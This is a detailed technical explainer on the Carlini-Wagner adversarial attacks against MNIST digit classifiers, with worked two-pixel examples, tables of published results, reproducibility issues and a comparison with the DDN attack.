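The code may not make it obvious whether misclassified images are included. Carlini's sample code never checks whether the classifier labels an image correctly. The version by Weng and colleagues has an option, on by default, to skip misclassified images. It works only when the program also picks targets from the classifier's predictions, so an untargeted run still includes those images.

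### Retrained copies and shared weights

People who reuse the reference classifier normally train their own copy. Training starts from random weights, shuffles the images and randomly switches off units, and the modified script does not fix the random seed. Two copies may therefore both classify 99.5% of the test images correctly but place the boundaries between digits slightly differently. This matters because a minimum-norm attack tries to find the distance to a boundary.

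One user of the released code replaced only the weights of the attacked model and reported, in an issue title listed by Ecosyste.ms, that "the examples are not adversarial any more". This is to be expected, because an attack that minimises distortion ends just beyond the decision boundary of one particular network, and a small shift in that boundary can put the image back on the correct side. Adversarial examples saved from one copy of the network are therefore a poor test of another, and the attack has to be run again on each copy.

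Sharing the trained weights would remove this source of variation. The reference classifier takes up about 1.25 megabytes at four bytes per parameter. In *mnist challenge*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) set up a public contest in which every entrant attacked the same robust MNIST network, which they had already trained. Rony and colleagues downloaded that network to test their attack, but they trained their own copy of the reference classifier. Their distortions for the Madry network can be compared directly with other results on the same weights, while those for the reference classifier include any difference that retraining made.

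Researchers who test only on one shared set of weights cannot tell whether a result holds beyond that training run. An attack might narrowly beat another on one trained copy of the classifier and lose to it on the next. Researchers making claims about the architecture should train several copies and report how much the results vary. Those testing a defence that changes training have to produce new weights anyway, but they can still publish them.

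### What a paper must state

For others to repeat the setup, a paper needs to give:

- the layers, the padding and the total number of parameters
- the trained weights, or the full training settings, including where dropout applies, which images were held out and the random seed
- the accuracy on all 10,000 unaltered test images
- the pixel range that the network expects, and the range used to measure distances
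- the positions of the attacked images in the test set
- whether the attacks were targeted, and how each target class was chosen
- whether "average" means one random target per image or the mean over all nine
- whether misclassified images count as zero or drop out, and how many there were
- the code and the versions of its software libraries, which Carlini's installation instructions leave out

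## How the three attacks work, step by step

Each attack starts from an image $x$ and a target class $t$, and uses the classifier's gradients to move the image towards that class. The L0 and L-infinity attacks are both based on the L2 attack. The L0 attack runs the L2 attack repeatedly on a shrinking set of pixels, and the L-infinity attack keeps its structure but measures distance differently.

### Replacing the condition on the label

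Carlini and Wagner begin with the targeted minimum-norm problem:

$$\text{minimise } D(x, x+\delta) \quad \text{such that } C(x+\delta)=t \text{ and } x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

Here $D$ is one of the three distances and $C$ gives the classifier's label. Gradient descent, which lowers a function by taking many short steps downhill, cannot work with the condition on the label. A slight change to a pixel usually leaves the label the same, and when the label does change, it jumps to another digit. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and doesn't show which direction leads to class $t$.

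The remedy is a loss $f$ that is positive while the classifier prefers another class, falls as the image gets closer to class $t$, and is zero or negative once the label is $t$. The attack adds this loss to the distance:

$$\text{minimise } D(x, x+\delta) + c \cdot f(x+\delta) \quad \text{such that } x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

The constant $c$ sets how much the distance can grow in exchange for a given reduction in $f$. For a suitable $c$, the best solution to this problem is also the best solution to the original one. The older L-BFGS attack has the same form, except that its constant multiplies the distance instead of the loss.

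Many functions could serve as $f$. Carlini and Wagner illustrated the idea in a talk with one minus the probability of the target class. After testing seven candidates, they chose a loss based on logits:

$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

The difference inside the brackets is the logit gap, the amount by which the highest logit among the other classes exceeds the target's logit. When the gap reaches zero, the two classes tie, and any further decrease makes $t$ the label. The constant $\kappa$, called the confidence, sets how far below zero the attack tries to push the gap. For the L2 attack, $D$ is the squared L2 distance.

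### An example with two pixels

Suppose an image has only two pixels, $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.4$, and the logit gap is $1 - 2a - b$. The gap is then 0.2, and the attack succeeds when the gap reaches zero. Brightening the pixels by $\Delta a$ and $\Delta b$ leaves a gap of $0.2 - 2\Delta a - \Delta b$.

Pixel $a$ has twice as much effect as pixel $b$, so the shortest successful change alters $a$ twice as much as $b$. That change is $\Delta a = 0.08$ and $\Delta b = 0.04$, with an L2 length of $\sqrt{0.0064 + 0.0016}$, or about 0.089.

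The attack does not know this answer and has to find it by minimising

$$\Delta a^2 + \Delta b^2 + c \cdot \max(0.2 - 2\Delta a - \Delta b,\; 0)$$

While the gap is positive, setting the two derivatives to zero gives $\Delta a = c$ and $\Delta b = c/2$. The remaining gap is $0.2 - 2.5c$, so $c$ must reach 0.08 to close it. With a smaller $c$, the attack finds a change too small to alter the label. With a larger $c$, the minimum stays at (0.08, 0.04), because past the tie the loss is flat and a larger change only adds distance.

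Squaring the distance makes this search gradual. With the plain L2 distance, the best change would be zero until $c$ reached about 0.45, and would then jump to (0.08, 0.04).

### Searching for c

In the two-pixel example, any $c$ above 0.08 gives the same minimum. In a real network, which is not linear, a large $c$ makes the early steps follow whichever direction lowers $f$ fastest, with almost no weight on distance. The search may then end at an adversarial example that is further from the original image than necessary.

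Carlini and Wagner tested values of $c$ from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST. The attack rarely succeeded when $c$ was below 0.1 and always succeeded when it was above 1, but these higher values produced larger distortions, so they look for the smallest $c$ that works. In 70% of cases, the resulting distortion was within 5% of what the best $c$ could achieve, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%.

Carlini (2016), in *l2_attack.py*, starts with $c = 0.001$ and multiplies it by 10 until the attack succeeds. The program then bisects: it tries the midpoint between the largest value that failed and the smallest that succeeded, and repeats. For the two-pixel image, its default of nine values would run as follows:

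| Value of c | Change to a | Change to b | Gap left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.1975 | Failure |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.175 | Failure |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0 | Success |
| 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.0275 | 0.0625 | Failure |
| 0.0775 | 0.0775 | 0.0388 | 0.0063 | Failure |
| 0.0888 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0 | Success |
| 0.0831 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0 | Success |
| 0.0803 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0 | Success |
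| 0.0789 | 0.0789 | 0.0395 | 0.0027 | Failure |

The search has narrowed the threshold to between 0.0789 and 0.0803. The table assumes that gradient descent finds the exact minimum for each $c$. In practice, the image moves back and forth across the boundary, so the program checks the label after every step. It keeps the closest successful image from all steps and all values of $c$.

The search for $c$ multiplies the attack's computation by the number of values tried. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a collection of attack programs, suggests fixing $c$ to save time. DDN, the later attack by Rony and colleagues, doesn't use this constant. It keeps the modified image on a sphere around the original, shrinking the sphere when the modified image is adversarial and enlarging it otherwise.

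Searching for $c$ is safer than fixing it in advance, because the right value depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 100 doesn't change the labels it assigns, but the gap in the two-pixel example grows from 0.2 to 20, and the smallest workable $c$ falls from 0.08 to 0.0008.

Later researchers tried to remove the dependence on scale from the loss itself. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced the difference of logits ratio, which divides a logit gap by the distance between the largest and third-largest logits, so that any common factor cancels. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) adopted a version of this ratio because extreme scaling can hide the gradient from an attack that uses plain logits. The ratio needs at least three classes, so *Busting the Paper Ballot*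 (2025), which studies attacks on classifiers of voting ballots, dropped the denominator. This left an untargeted form of the Carlini-Wagner loss, which worked as expected in those experiments.

### The confidence constant

Carlini and Wagner set $\kappa = 0$ in their main experiments, so the attack stops raising the target class's score relative to the others once it equals the highest of them. This is the right setting for measuring the distance to the nearest adversarial example, but the examples it produces are fragile. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, points out that a slight further change to such an image may cause it to be assigned to another class.

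With a positive $\kappa$, the target class's logit must exceed every other logit by at least $\kappa$. In the two-pixel example, $\kappa = 0.1$ requires the gap to fall from 0.2 to −0.1. The smallest change is then (0.12, 0.06), its length increases from 0.089 to 0.134, and $c$ must be at least 0.12. Distortions measured at different values of $\kappa$ are therefore not comparable. Larger values are useful mainly for making examples that also fool a second network, as in one test of defences.

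### The test of seven losses

Carlini and Wagner compared their seven losses on 1,000 random MNIST images. For each image, target and loss, they tried 20 values of $c$ with 10,000 steps of gradient descent each. They also tried three ways of keeping pixels valid and chose a change of variables. The table gives the average distortion and success rate with that method. Two of the losses use the softplus function, $\log(1+e^u)$, which is a smooth approximation of $\max(u, 0)$.

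| Loss | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$, cross-entropy | 2.46 (100%) | 4.35 (100%) | 7.76 (100%) |
| $f_2$, probability gap, cut off at zero | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| $f_3$, softplus of the probability gap | 4.54 (77%) | 3.47 (44%) | 3.09 (17%) |
| $f_4$, 0.5 minus the target's probability, cut off at zero | 5.01 (86%) | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |
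| $f_5$, a logarithm of the target's probability | 1.97 (100%) | 3.58 (100%) | 6.42 (100%) |
| $f_6$, logit gap, cut off at zero | 1.94 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |
| $f_7$, softplus of the logit gap | 1.96 (100%) | 3.53 (100%) | 6.20 (100%) |

(These averages are probably squared distances, and so not comparable with the main results.)

The logit gap $f_6$ had the lowest average distortion among the losses that always succeeded, and all three attacks use it. Some of the averages for $f_2$, $f_3$ and $f_4$ are misleadingly low because they cover only the successful attacks. In the worst case, $f_2$ averaged 2.93 against 6.03 for the logit gap, but it reached the target on only 18% of images, presumably the easy ones.

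The loss $f_6$ outperforms its smooth version $f_7$ by at most 3% and $f_5$ by at most 6%. The important difference is between these losses and the three that use probabilities directly.

The formula printed for $f_5$ in this test, $-\log(2F(x')_t - 2)$, cannot be right, because $F(x')_t$ is a probability and never exceeds 1, so the expression inside the logarithm is never positive. The obvious correction, $-\log(2F(x')_t)$, differs from cross-entropy only by a constant and should have produced the same results as $f_1$. Anyone repeating the comparison can reproduce the rows for the logit gap but would have to guess at $f_5$.

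### Why probabilities mislead the search

Carlini and Wagner explain the differences by how steep each loss is at different stages of the search. Take $f_4$, which depends on the probability of the target class. With two classes, that probability is

$$F(x')_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{g}}$$

where $g$ is the logit gap, and it changes at a rate of $F(x')_t(1 - F(x')_t)$ as the gap closes. When the gap is 14, the rate is about 0.0000008. At the boundary it is 0.25, some 300,000 times as high.

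No single value of $c$ works both near the original image and where the target class's probability starts to rise. Near the original image, the loss hardly responds to small changes, so a moderate $c$ leaves the image almost unchanged. If $c$ is large enough to change the image, the loss far outweighs the distance term once the probability starts to rise, and the attack then follows the steepest route to the target class.

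Carlini and Wagner's measurements fit this account. The average gradient was about $2^{-20}$ at the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example. When they let $c$ range from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{10}$, the average $c$ required for $f_4$ was about a million.

Using logits avoids the problem because they change much more steadily. Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line from each of the first 1,000 test images to its adversarial example and recorded the target's logit along the way. The logit's correlation with a straight line was above 0.9 on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. If the gap between the logits closes at a roughly constant rate, the balance between distance and loss also stays roughly constant, and a single $c$ can work for the whole search.

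Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst of the seven losses and give the same explanation, that its gradient is tiny at the original image and grows quickly near the boundary. Their table does not support that ranking. Attacks using cross-entropy always succeeded, with average distances 25% to 29% above those for the logit gap, or about 13% if the table lists squared distances. The losses based directly on probabilities did far worse.

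The explanation is correct for the cross-entropy of the true label, which an untargeted attack tries to raise. Its gradient with respect to the true class's logit has size $1 - F(x)_y$, which is almost zero when the classifier is confident. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* notes that limited numerical precision can make the gradient exactly zero when the network is very confident.

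In a targeted attack, the loss is the cross-entropy of the target class, $-\log F(x')_t$. Its gradient with respect to the target's logit has size $1 - F(x')_t$, which weakens as the attack succeeds, from close to 1 at the original image to about 0.5 when the target ties with another class. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) describes the same pattern in attacks meant to transfer between networks, where the gradient fades after several steps, once the other classes have lost nearly all their probability.

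Targeted cross-entropy probably does worse for other reasons. It depends on all nine other classes, so part of the change to the image may go into suppressing digits that no longer compete with the target. With only two classes, it would equal $f_7$ plus a constant, and $f_7$ did almost as well as the logit gap. Another version of the paper adds that the attack can keep lowering cross-entropy by moving much further from the original image, so it ends at very confident but distant adversarial examples. The logit gap with $\kappa = 0$ stops falling once the target has the largest logit, so the attack gains nothing by moving further.

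### Keeping pixels between 0 and 1

An attack that follows the gradient freely will push some pixels below 0 or above 1. Carlini and Wagner tested three ways to prevent this:

- **Projected gradient descent** takes a normal step and then moves every pixel that has left the range back to its edge. This can confuse an optimiser that remembers earlier steps, because the pixel is no longer where the optimiser left it.
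- **Clipped gradient descent** lets the stored values leave the range but clips them before they enter the loss. A stored value of 1.3 then has the same effect as 1, so its gradient is zero and the search may not find its way back.
- **A change of variables** expresses each pixel through another number $w_i$ that can take any value.

The change of variables uses the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1:

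$$x'_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh(w_i) + 1\right)$$

Whatever value $w_i$ takes, the pixel stays between 0 and 1. In the two-pixel example, the original image has $w$ values of about −0.69 and −0.20, and the closest adversarial example, with pixels at 0.28 and 0.44, has −0.47 and −0.12. The full L2 attack therefore searches for the $w$ that minimises

$$\left\|\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1) - x\right\|_2^2 + c \cdot f\left(\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)\right)$$

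With the logit gap as the loss, projection and the change of variables performed similarly. The average-case results were 3.41 for projection and 3.47 for the change of variables, and the worst-case results were 5.89 and 6.03. Clipping was clearly worse, at 4.11 and 7.50. Carlini and Wagner chose the change of variables, although projection was slightly better in both comparisons. The choice between the two mattered more for weak losses. With the probability gap $f_2$, projection reached 74% of random targets and the change of variables only 44%.

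The change of variables makes the gradient very small for blank pixels, which make up most of an MNIST image. A pixel of exactly 0 would need a $w$ of minus infinity, so Carlini's program shrinks the values slightly before converting them, which puts blank pixels at about $w = -7.6$. Changing $w$ there hardly changes the pixel, so the gradient is about a million times smaller than for a mid-grey pixel.

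### The optimiser and its starting points

The optimiser is Adam, a form of gradient descent that adjusts the step for each variable separately. For every $w_i$ it keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient $g$ and a running average $v$ of the squared gradient. The program *attack_cw.py*, an L-infinity version of the attack by other programmers, writes out the calculation:

$$m \leftarrow 0.9\,m + 0.1\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow 0.999\,v + 0.001\,g^2, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}}$$

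The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. A tiny constant in the denominator, left out here, prevents division by zero. On the first step, the fraction is 1 or −1 for every variable whose gradient is not negligible, so each of these variables moves by $\eta$ however steep the loss is. Later steps are usually smaller, because gradients that keep changing sign cancel in $m$ but not in $v$.

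This scaling helps blank pixels, whose tiny gradients would otherwise produce tiny steps. But Carlini's program uses a learning rate of 0.01, so a blank pixel, which starts at $w = -7.6$, still takes roughly 650 steps to reach a pixel value of 0.1. An attack that stops after 100 steps can hardly change the blank part of the image.

Carlini and Wagner also tried ordinary gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum. Both found adversarial examples as good as Adam's but needed many more steps. With Adam, the search reached 95% of its final quality within 1,000 steps in 92% of cases, but Carlini and Wagner ran all 10,000 steps for completeness.

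Gradient descent can also stop at a local minimum, a point where every small step makes the result worse although a better solution exists elsewhere. To reduce this risk, the attack described in the paper runs the search from several random starting points, drawn from a ball around the original image whose radius is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. According to another version of the paper, this lowered distortion by 12% on average. The program *l2_attack.py* starts only once for each value of $c$, from the original image, so it may give somewhat larger distortions than the attack described in the paper.

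### Rounding to whole grey levels

The search treats pixels as continuous numbers, so Carlini and Wagner round the result to the nearest of the 256 grey levels. Rounding can undo an attack that has only just crossed the classifier's decision boundary.

In the two-pixel example, the original pixels, 0.2 and 0.4, are grey levels 51 and 102. The adversarial values, 0.28 and 0.44, correspond to 71.4 and 112.2, which round to 71 and 112. The gap is then $(255 - 2 \times 71 - 112)/255 = 1/255$, so rounding has put the image back on the original class's side of the boundary.

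The repair is a greedy search that changes one pixel at a time by one grey level. Raising pixel $a$ from 71 to 72 changes the gap to −1/255 and restores the target label. The L2 length rises from 0.089 to 0.091. Carlini and Wagner say this repair never failed, and their success rates are for images after rounding.

Rounding has little effect on distortion on MNIST. It moves each pixel by at most half a grey level, so over 784 pixels it adds at most about 0.055 to the L2 distance, compared with an average distance of 1.36 in the best case. The effect is more serious on CIFAR-10, where images have 3,072 values and rounding can add up to 0.11 to an average of only 0.17. Rounding was mostly not a problem for earlier attacks, because JSMA sets pixels to 0 or 255 anyway, and the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 0.1 changes pixels by about 25 grey levels.

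### The L0 attack

Gradient descent cannot directly reduce the number of changed pixels, because the gradient of that count is zero wherever it exists. If an attack has changed a pixel by 0.3, reducing the change to 0.2 or 0.1 leaves the count the same, and only reducing it to exactly zero lowers the count.

Carlini and Wagner work by elimination instead:

1. Allow every pixel to change.
2. Run the L2 attack on the allowed pixels.
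3. If it succeeds, find the pixel whose change contributed least to closing the logit gap.
4. Return that pixel to its original value, fix it there for good, and go back to step 2.
5. If the L2 attack fails, return the last adversarial example it found.

The L0 attack estimates a pixel's contribution by multiplying its change by the gradient of the loss for that pixel. In the two-pixel example, the L2 attack first returns (0.08, 0.04). The gap falls by 2 for each unit of change in $a$ and by 1 for each unit in $b$, so the contributions are 0.16 and 0.04. The L0 attack fixes $b$, which contributes less, and runs the L2 attack again. Closing the gap with $a$ alone takes a change of 0.1. Fixing $a$ as well leaves nothing to change, so the next run fails and the L0 attack returns the solution that changes only $a$.

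Choosing the pixel with the smallest change, ignoring the gradient, is simpler but led to L0 distances 1.5 times as large. A small change to an influential pixel can affect the classification more than a large change to a pixel the classifier hardly uses.

The formula in the paper selects the pixel with the smallest product of gradient and change, but a helpful change lowers the loss, so its product is negative. In the example, the products are −0.16 and −0.04, so the formula selects $a$ even though it is the more useful pixel. Carlini (2016), in *l0_attack.py*, uses absolute values, which gives the intended order. With $\kappa = 0$, the loss is also flat once the attack has succeeded, so its gradient is zero for every pixel. A new implementation should use the gradient of the logit gap instead.

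The L0 attack starts with a very low $c$, doubles it after each failure, and stops once $c$ passes a large limit. In the example, starting from 0.001, it would fail up to 0.064 and succeed at 0.128. Carlini's program starts the next round from this value. That round needs a $c$ of at least 0.1, so it would succeed on the first try.

Two shortcuts make the attack fast enough to use. Each round starts from the previous round's solution, which is usually close to the new one because only a few pixels have become unavailable. The program also fixes several pixels at a time early on, up to about 0.3 times the square root of the number of changed pixels. This limit is six pixels when 400 have changed and one when 11 or fewer remain changed. With these shortcuts, the L0 attack takes about as long on MNIST as an L2 attack with one starting point.

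JSMA adds changed pixels pair by pair, so it has to predict which ones will be useful before it has a working adversarial example, whereas the elimination method has one at every step. The elimination method is still greedy, because once it fixes a pixel at its original value, it never lets that pixel change again. A different set with fewer changed pixels may therefore exist.

### The L-infinity attack

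L-infinity distance is differentiable almost everywhere, but its gradient is nonzero only for the pixel with the largest change. Carlini and Wagner tried minimising $c \cdot f(x+\delta) + \|\delta\|_\infty$ directly and got very poor results.

Carlini and Wagner give an example with two pixels, one changed by 0.5 and the other by slightly less. The distance term reduces only the larger change, so the loss can still increase the smaller one. After a step, the second pixel has the larger change, and the distance term acts on that pixel instead. The search may keep alternating in this way without reducing both changes together.

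The solution is to penalise every pixel whose change exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{minimise } c \cdot f(x+\delta) + \sum_i \max(|\delta_i| - \tau,\; 0)$$

The penalty now applies to each of the two pixels exactly when its change is above the threshold $\tau$. The threshold starts at 1, which allows any change. Each time the attack succeeds with all changes below $\tau$, it multiplies $\tau$ by 0.9 and continues from that solution. It stops when it can no longer meet the threshold. It chooses $c$ by doubling, as the L0 attack does.

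(The paper prints the penalty without the absolute value. Taken literally, that would leave pixels free to get darker by any amount. The code in *attack_cw.py* includes the absolute value.)

In the two-pixel example, the smallest possible L-infinity change brightens both pixels equally. This closes the gap by 3 for every unit of change, so each pixel has to change by 0.2/3, or about 0.067. After 25 reductions the threshold is 0.0718, and the attack can still succeed. At the next threshold, 0.0646, changing both pixels would close only 0.194 of the 0.2 gap, so the attack stops.

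Its answer lies between 0.0667 and 0.0718, up to 8% above the minimum. Multiplying by 0.9 makes an error of this kind unavoidable, but the error can't exceed about 11% if each round finds a solution whenever one exists. A factor closer to 1 would give a more precise answer but take more rounds.

Most of the early rounds achieve little, because a threshold of 0.9 or 0.8 hardly restricts the changes. The code in *attack_cw.py* reduces the number of these rounds by lowering $\tau$ to the largest change to any pixel before multiplying by 0.9. It also stops once $\tau$ reaches 1/256, about one grey level.

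For the two-pixel image, the best solutions under the three distances are all different:

| Distance minimised | Change to a | Change to b | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.089 | 0.08 |
| L0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| L-infinity | 0.067 | 0.067 | 2 | 0.094 | 0.067 |

### Results on the MNIST classifier

The table compares the results of Carlini and Wagner's three attacks with those of earlier methods. JSMA appears in two versions, one that uses the network's logits and one that uses its probabilities. If an attack's success rate is below 100%, the rate is given in brackets and the average covers only the successes.

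| Distance and attack | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, Carlini-Wagner | 8.5 | 16 | 33 |
| L0, JSMA with logits | 20 | 56 | 180 (98%) |
| L0, JSMA with probabilities | 17 | 45 | 100 |
| L2, Carlini-Wagner | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| L2, DeepFool | 2.11 | – | – |
| L-infinity, Carlini-Wagner | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| L-infinity, fast gradient sign | 0.22 | 0.26 (42%) | – (0%) |
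| L-infinity, iterated gradient sign | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.26 |

The improvement over earlier attacks is largest for L0, and it grows as the target class gets harder to reach. The better version of JSMA changes twice as many pixels as the new L0 attack for the easiest target class and three times as many for the hardest. For a random target, the new attack changes 16 pixels, or 2% of the image.

Under L2, DeepFool's distortion is 55% larger than the new attack's in the best case, the only case that applies to DeepFool because it is untargeted. These results omit L-BFGS, the attack most similar to the new L2 attack, but another version of the paper includes it. On a smaller MNIST network with random targets, L-BFGS needed an average L2 distortion of 3.24, compared with 1.51 for the new attack. The two attacks differ in their loss, optimiser and method of keeping pixels valid, so this comparison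 does not isolate the logit gap's contribution.

Under L-infinity, the iterated gradient sign method needed larger distortions than the Carlini and Wagner attack, by 8% in the best case, 19% for a random target and 13% in the worst case. It is also far simpler and about ten times as fast. The single-step method is a weak comparison for targeted attacks because it reached only 42% of the random targets and none of the hardest ones. Its average distortion of 0.26 covers only those successes, so it understates the gap between the single-step method and the Carlini and Wagner attack.

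The changes to the digits are also easier to see under some distances than others. Carlini and Wagner found almost all the L2 examples indistinguishable from the originals. The L0 changes were visible because the few pixels that change have to change a lot. Turning a 7 into a 6 was the most visible case under L0 and L-infinity, and one of the few visible cases under L2.

Carlini and Wagner also started the attacks from an entirely black image, targeting each digit in turn. When Papernot and colleagues did this with JSMA, a person could recognise the target digit in the results for 0, 2, 3 and 5. The new attacks changed the image so little that none of the digits was recognisable. The digit 1 required no change, because the network already classified the black image as a 1.

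## Giving each attack a fair budget and correct code

The name "Carlini-Wagner attack" refers to a loss and a general method, though many papers report results as if it described the full procedure. Experimenters still choose how many values of $c$ to try, how many steps to run for each, and how large the steps are. These choices, like mistakes in the code, can change the measured distortion by more than the difference between two rival attacks.

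### One name, many procedures

When Carlini and Wagner compared losses, they ran the optimiser 20 times, each time with one value of $c$ and for 10,000 steps. The program that Carlini released runs it nine times. According to a comment in the code, larger learning rates "converge faster to less accurate results".

Later researchers often ran the attack for less time. In *Luring of Transferable Adversarial Perturbations in the Black-Box Paradigm*, Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2020) made ten searches of 500 steps with a learning rate ten times Carlini's. In *Smooth Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) used the same learning rate, started $c$ at 15 and set the confidence constant to 1 on MNIST. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong (2020) ran 100 steps to measure how accuracy falls as the permitted distortion grows.

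The Perceptron Robustness Benchmark, whose code follows Carlini's, makes five searches of 1,000 steps by default. So does the version in MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.carlini_wagner*. A dash in the table marks a missing value.

| Source | Searches × steps | Learning rate | First value of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, comparison of losses | 20 × 10,000 | – | – |
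| Carlini, released program | 9 × 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Rony and colleagues, long run | 9 × 10,000 | – | 0.01 |
| Rony and colleagues, short runs on MNIST | 1 × 100 | 0.1 | 1 |
| | 4 × 25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Bernhard and colleagues | 10 × 500 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues, MNIST | – | 0.1 | 15 |
| Dong | – × 100 | – | – |
| Perceptron Robustness Benchmark, default | 5 × 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
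| MindSpore, default | 5 × 1,000 | 0.005 | – |

The longest runs in the table allow 2,000 times as many steps as the shortest. Even runs set to "9 × 10,000" can use different amounts of computation. Rony and colleagues let each search stop early once it no longer improved, and used about 54,000 gradients per image on MNIST instead of 90,000. A copy of Carlini's program in the code for EAD, the variant with an L1 penalty, turns early stopping off.

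The number of searches also limits how precisely the attack can adjust $c$. Rony and colleagues found that the best value on MNIST ranged from about 0.0005 to 32, depending on the image and the network. If an image needs a $c$ of at least 32, and the program starts at 0.01 and multiplies by 10 after each failure, as Carlini's does, five searches would try 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. Only the last would succeed, but 100 is about three times the value needed, and no searches would be left to reduce it.

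The results of Zhang and colleagues show what a badly set baseline can look like. They added a constraint to the Carlini-Wagner attack that makes the perturbation smooth wherever the image is smooth. On their MNIST network, every attack in this comparison succeeded on all images:

| Attack | Mean L2 distortion |
|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 2.49 |
| Carlini-Wagner with the smoothness constraint | 1.97 |
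| Projected gradient descent, with several distortion limits | 1.71 |

Zhang and colleagues were surprised that the constraint lowered the distortion. It cannot lower the true minimum, because the unconstrained attack can also choose any smooth perturbation. The 2.49 figure therefore shows that the unconstrained search stopped well short of the best solution. Projected gradient descent, a simpler attack, still did better, even though they ran it with a handful of distortion limits for the whole dataset.

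They suggest that the Adam optimiser's handling of the distance penalty may be part of the cause. The confidence constant of 1 may also have contributed on MNIST, since it makes the attack aim past the class boundary. It cannot be the whole explanation, because on ImageNet they set the constant to 0 and the Carlini-Wagner distortion was still more than twice that of projected gradient descent. Their network differs from the reference classifier, so 2.49 cannot be used to judge the distortions in the original paper, but it does make their comparison poor evidence that smoothness improves an attack.

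### How DDN works

Rony and colleagues designed DDN, short for "decoupled direction and norm", to avoid the search for $c$. The attack uses the gradient to choose the perturbation's direction and separately adjusts its length based on the classifier's predicted label.

The untargeted version starts from the original image with a radius $\epsilon$ of 1, and then repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for the correct label and rescale it to length $\alpha$.
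2. Add the rescaled gradient to the perturbation $\delta$.
3. Reduce the radius by 5% if the current image already fools the classifier, and increase it by 5% if it does not.
4. Rescale the perturbation so that its length equals the radius.
5. Clip the pixels to the range from 0 to 1 and round them to whole grey levels.

At the end, the attack returns the closest adversarial example it has found. In symbols, with $g$ for the gradient and $\gamma = 0.05$:

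$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad \epsilon \leftarrow (1 \pm \gamma)\,\epsilon, \qquad x' = x + \epsilon\frac{\delta}{\|\delta\|_2}$$

The step length $\alpha$ falls gradually from 1 to 0.01 over the run. Rescaling the gradient keeps the steps from becoming tiny when the classifier is confident.

For the two-pixel image from the previous section, the smallest successful L2 change is 0.0894. Because that example is linear, the first gradient points in the best direction, and DDN only has to adjust the radius. If we ignore the rounding, the radius rises to 1.05 at the first step, because the original image is not adversarial, and then falls by 5% a step. After 49 steps it is 0.0895. In a real network the gradient changes direction as the image moves, so DDN has to search for the direction and the radius at the same time.

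Once the radius reaches the boundary, the attack alternates between success and failure. An increase followed by a decrease multiplies the radius by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, which shortens the perturbation by 0.25%. This gives a finer search than single changes of 5% would.

Rony and colleagues chose 5% to suit a run of 100 steps. The smallest possible change to a stored image is one grey level in one pixel, an L2 distance of 1/255. The radius has to fall below 1.5/255, or about 0.006, for rounding to produce a change that small. Shrinking the radius by 5% at each of 100 steps brings it from 1 to roughly that value.

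### The comparison on MNIST

Rony and colleagues trained the reference architecture and ran untargeted attacks on the first 1,000 test images. They ran the Carlini-Wagner attack and DDN on the same graphics card, with all the images in a single batch.

| Attack | Budget | Success | Mean L2 | Median L2 | Gradients per image | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 9 × 10,000 | 100% | 1.396 | 1.412 | 54,007 | 856.8 |
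| Carlini-Wagner | 1 × 100 | 99.4% | 1.592 | 1.641 | 100 | 1.7 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 4 × 25 | 100% | 1.738 | 1.740 | 100 | 1.7 |
| DeepFool | 100 | 75.4% | 1.969 | 2.291 | 98 | – |
| DDN | 100 | 100% | 1.456 | 1.451 | 100 | 1.5 |
| DDN | 300 | 100% | 1.436 | 1.439 | 300 | 4.5 |
| DDN | 1,000 | 100% | 1.424 | 1.434 | 1,000 | 14.9 |

The means cover successful attacks only. The medians cover all images and count each failure as the distance to a uniform grey image.

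With 100 gradients, DDN's mean distortion is 9% below that of the better Carlini-Wagner setting. A long run of the Carlini-Wagner attack does better than DDN, whose mean distortion is still 2% higher after 1,000 steps. Rony and colleagues did not run DDN for 54,000 steps, so their comparison doesn't show which attack would do better with that much time. DDN may also be at a slight disadvantage because its distortions include the effect of rounding to whole grey levels, a step they describe only for DDN.

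The short Carlini-Wagner runs are a fair baseline because Rony and colleagues retuned the attack for those runs. They tried five learning rates from 0.01 to 1 and seven starting values of $c$ from 0.001 to 1,000, and kept the combination with the lowest median distortion. They used the same DDN settings on every dataset.

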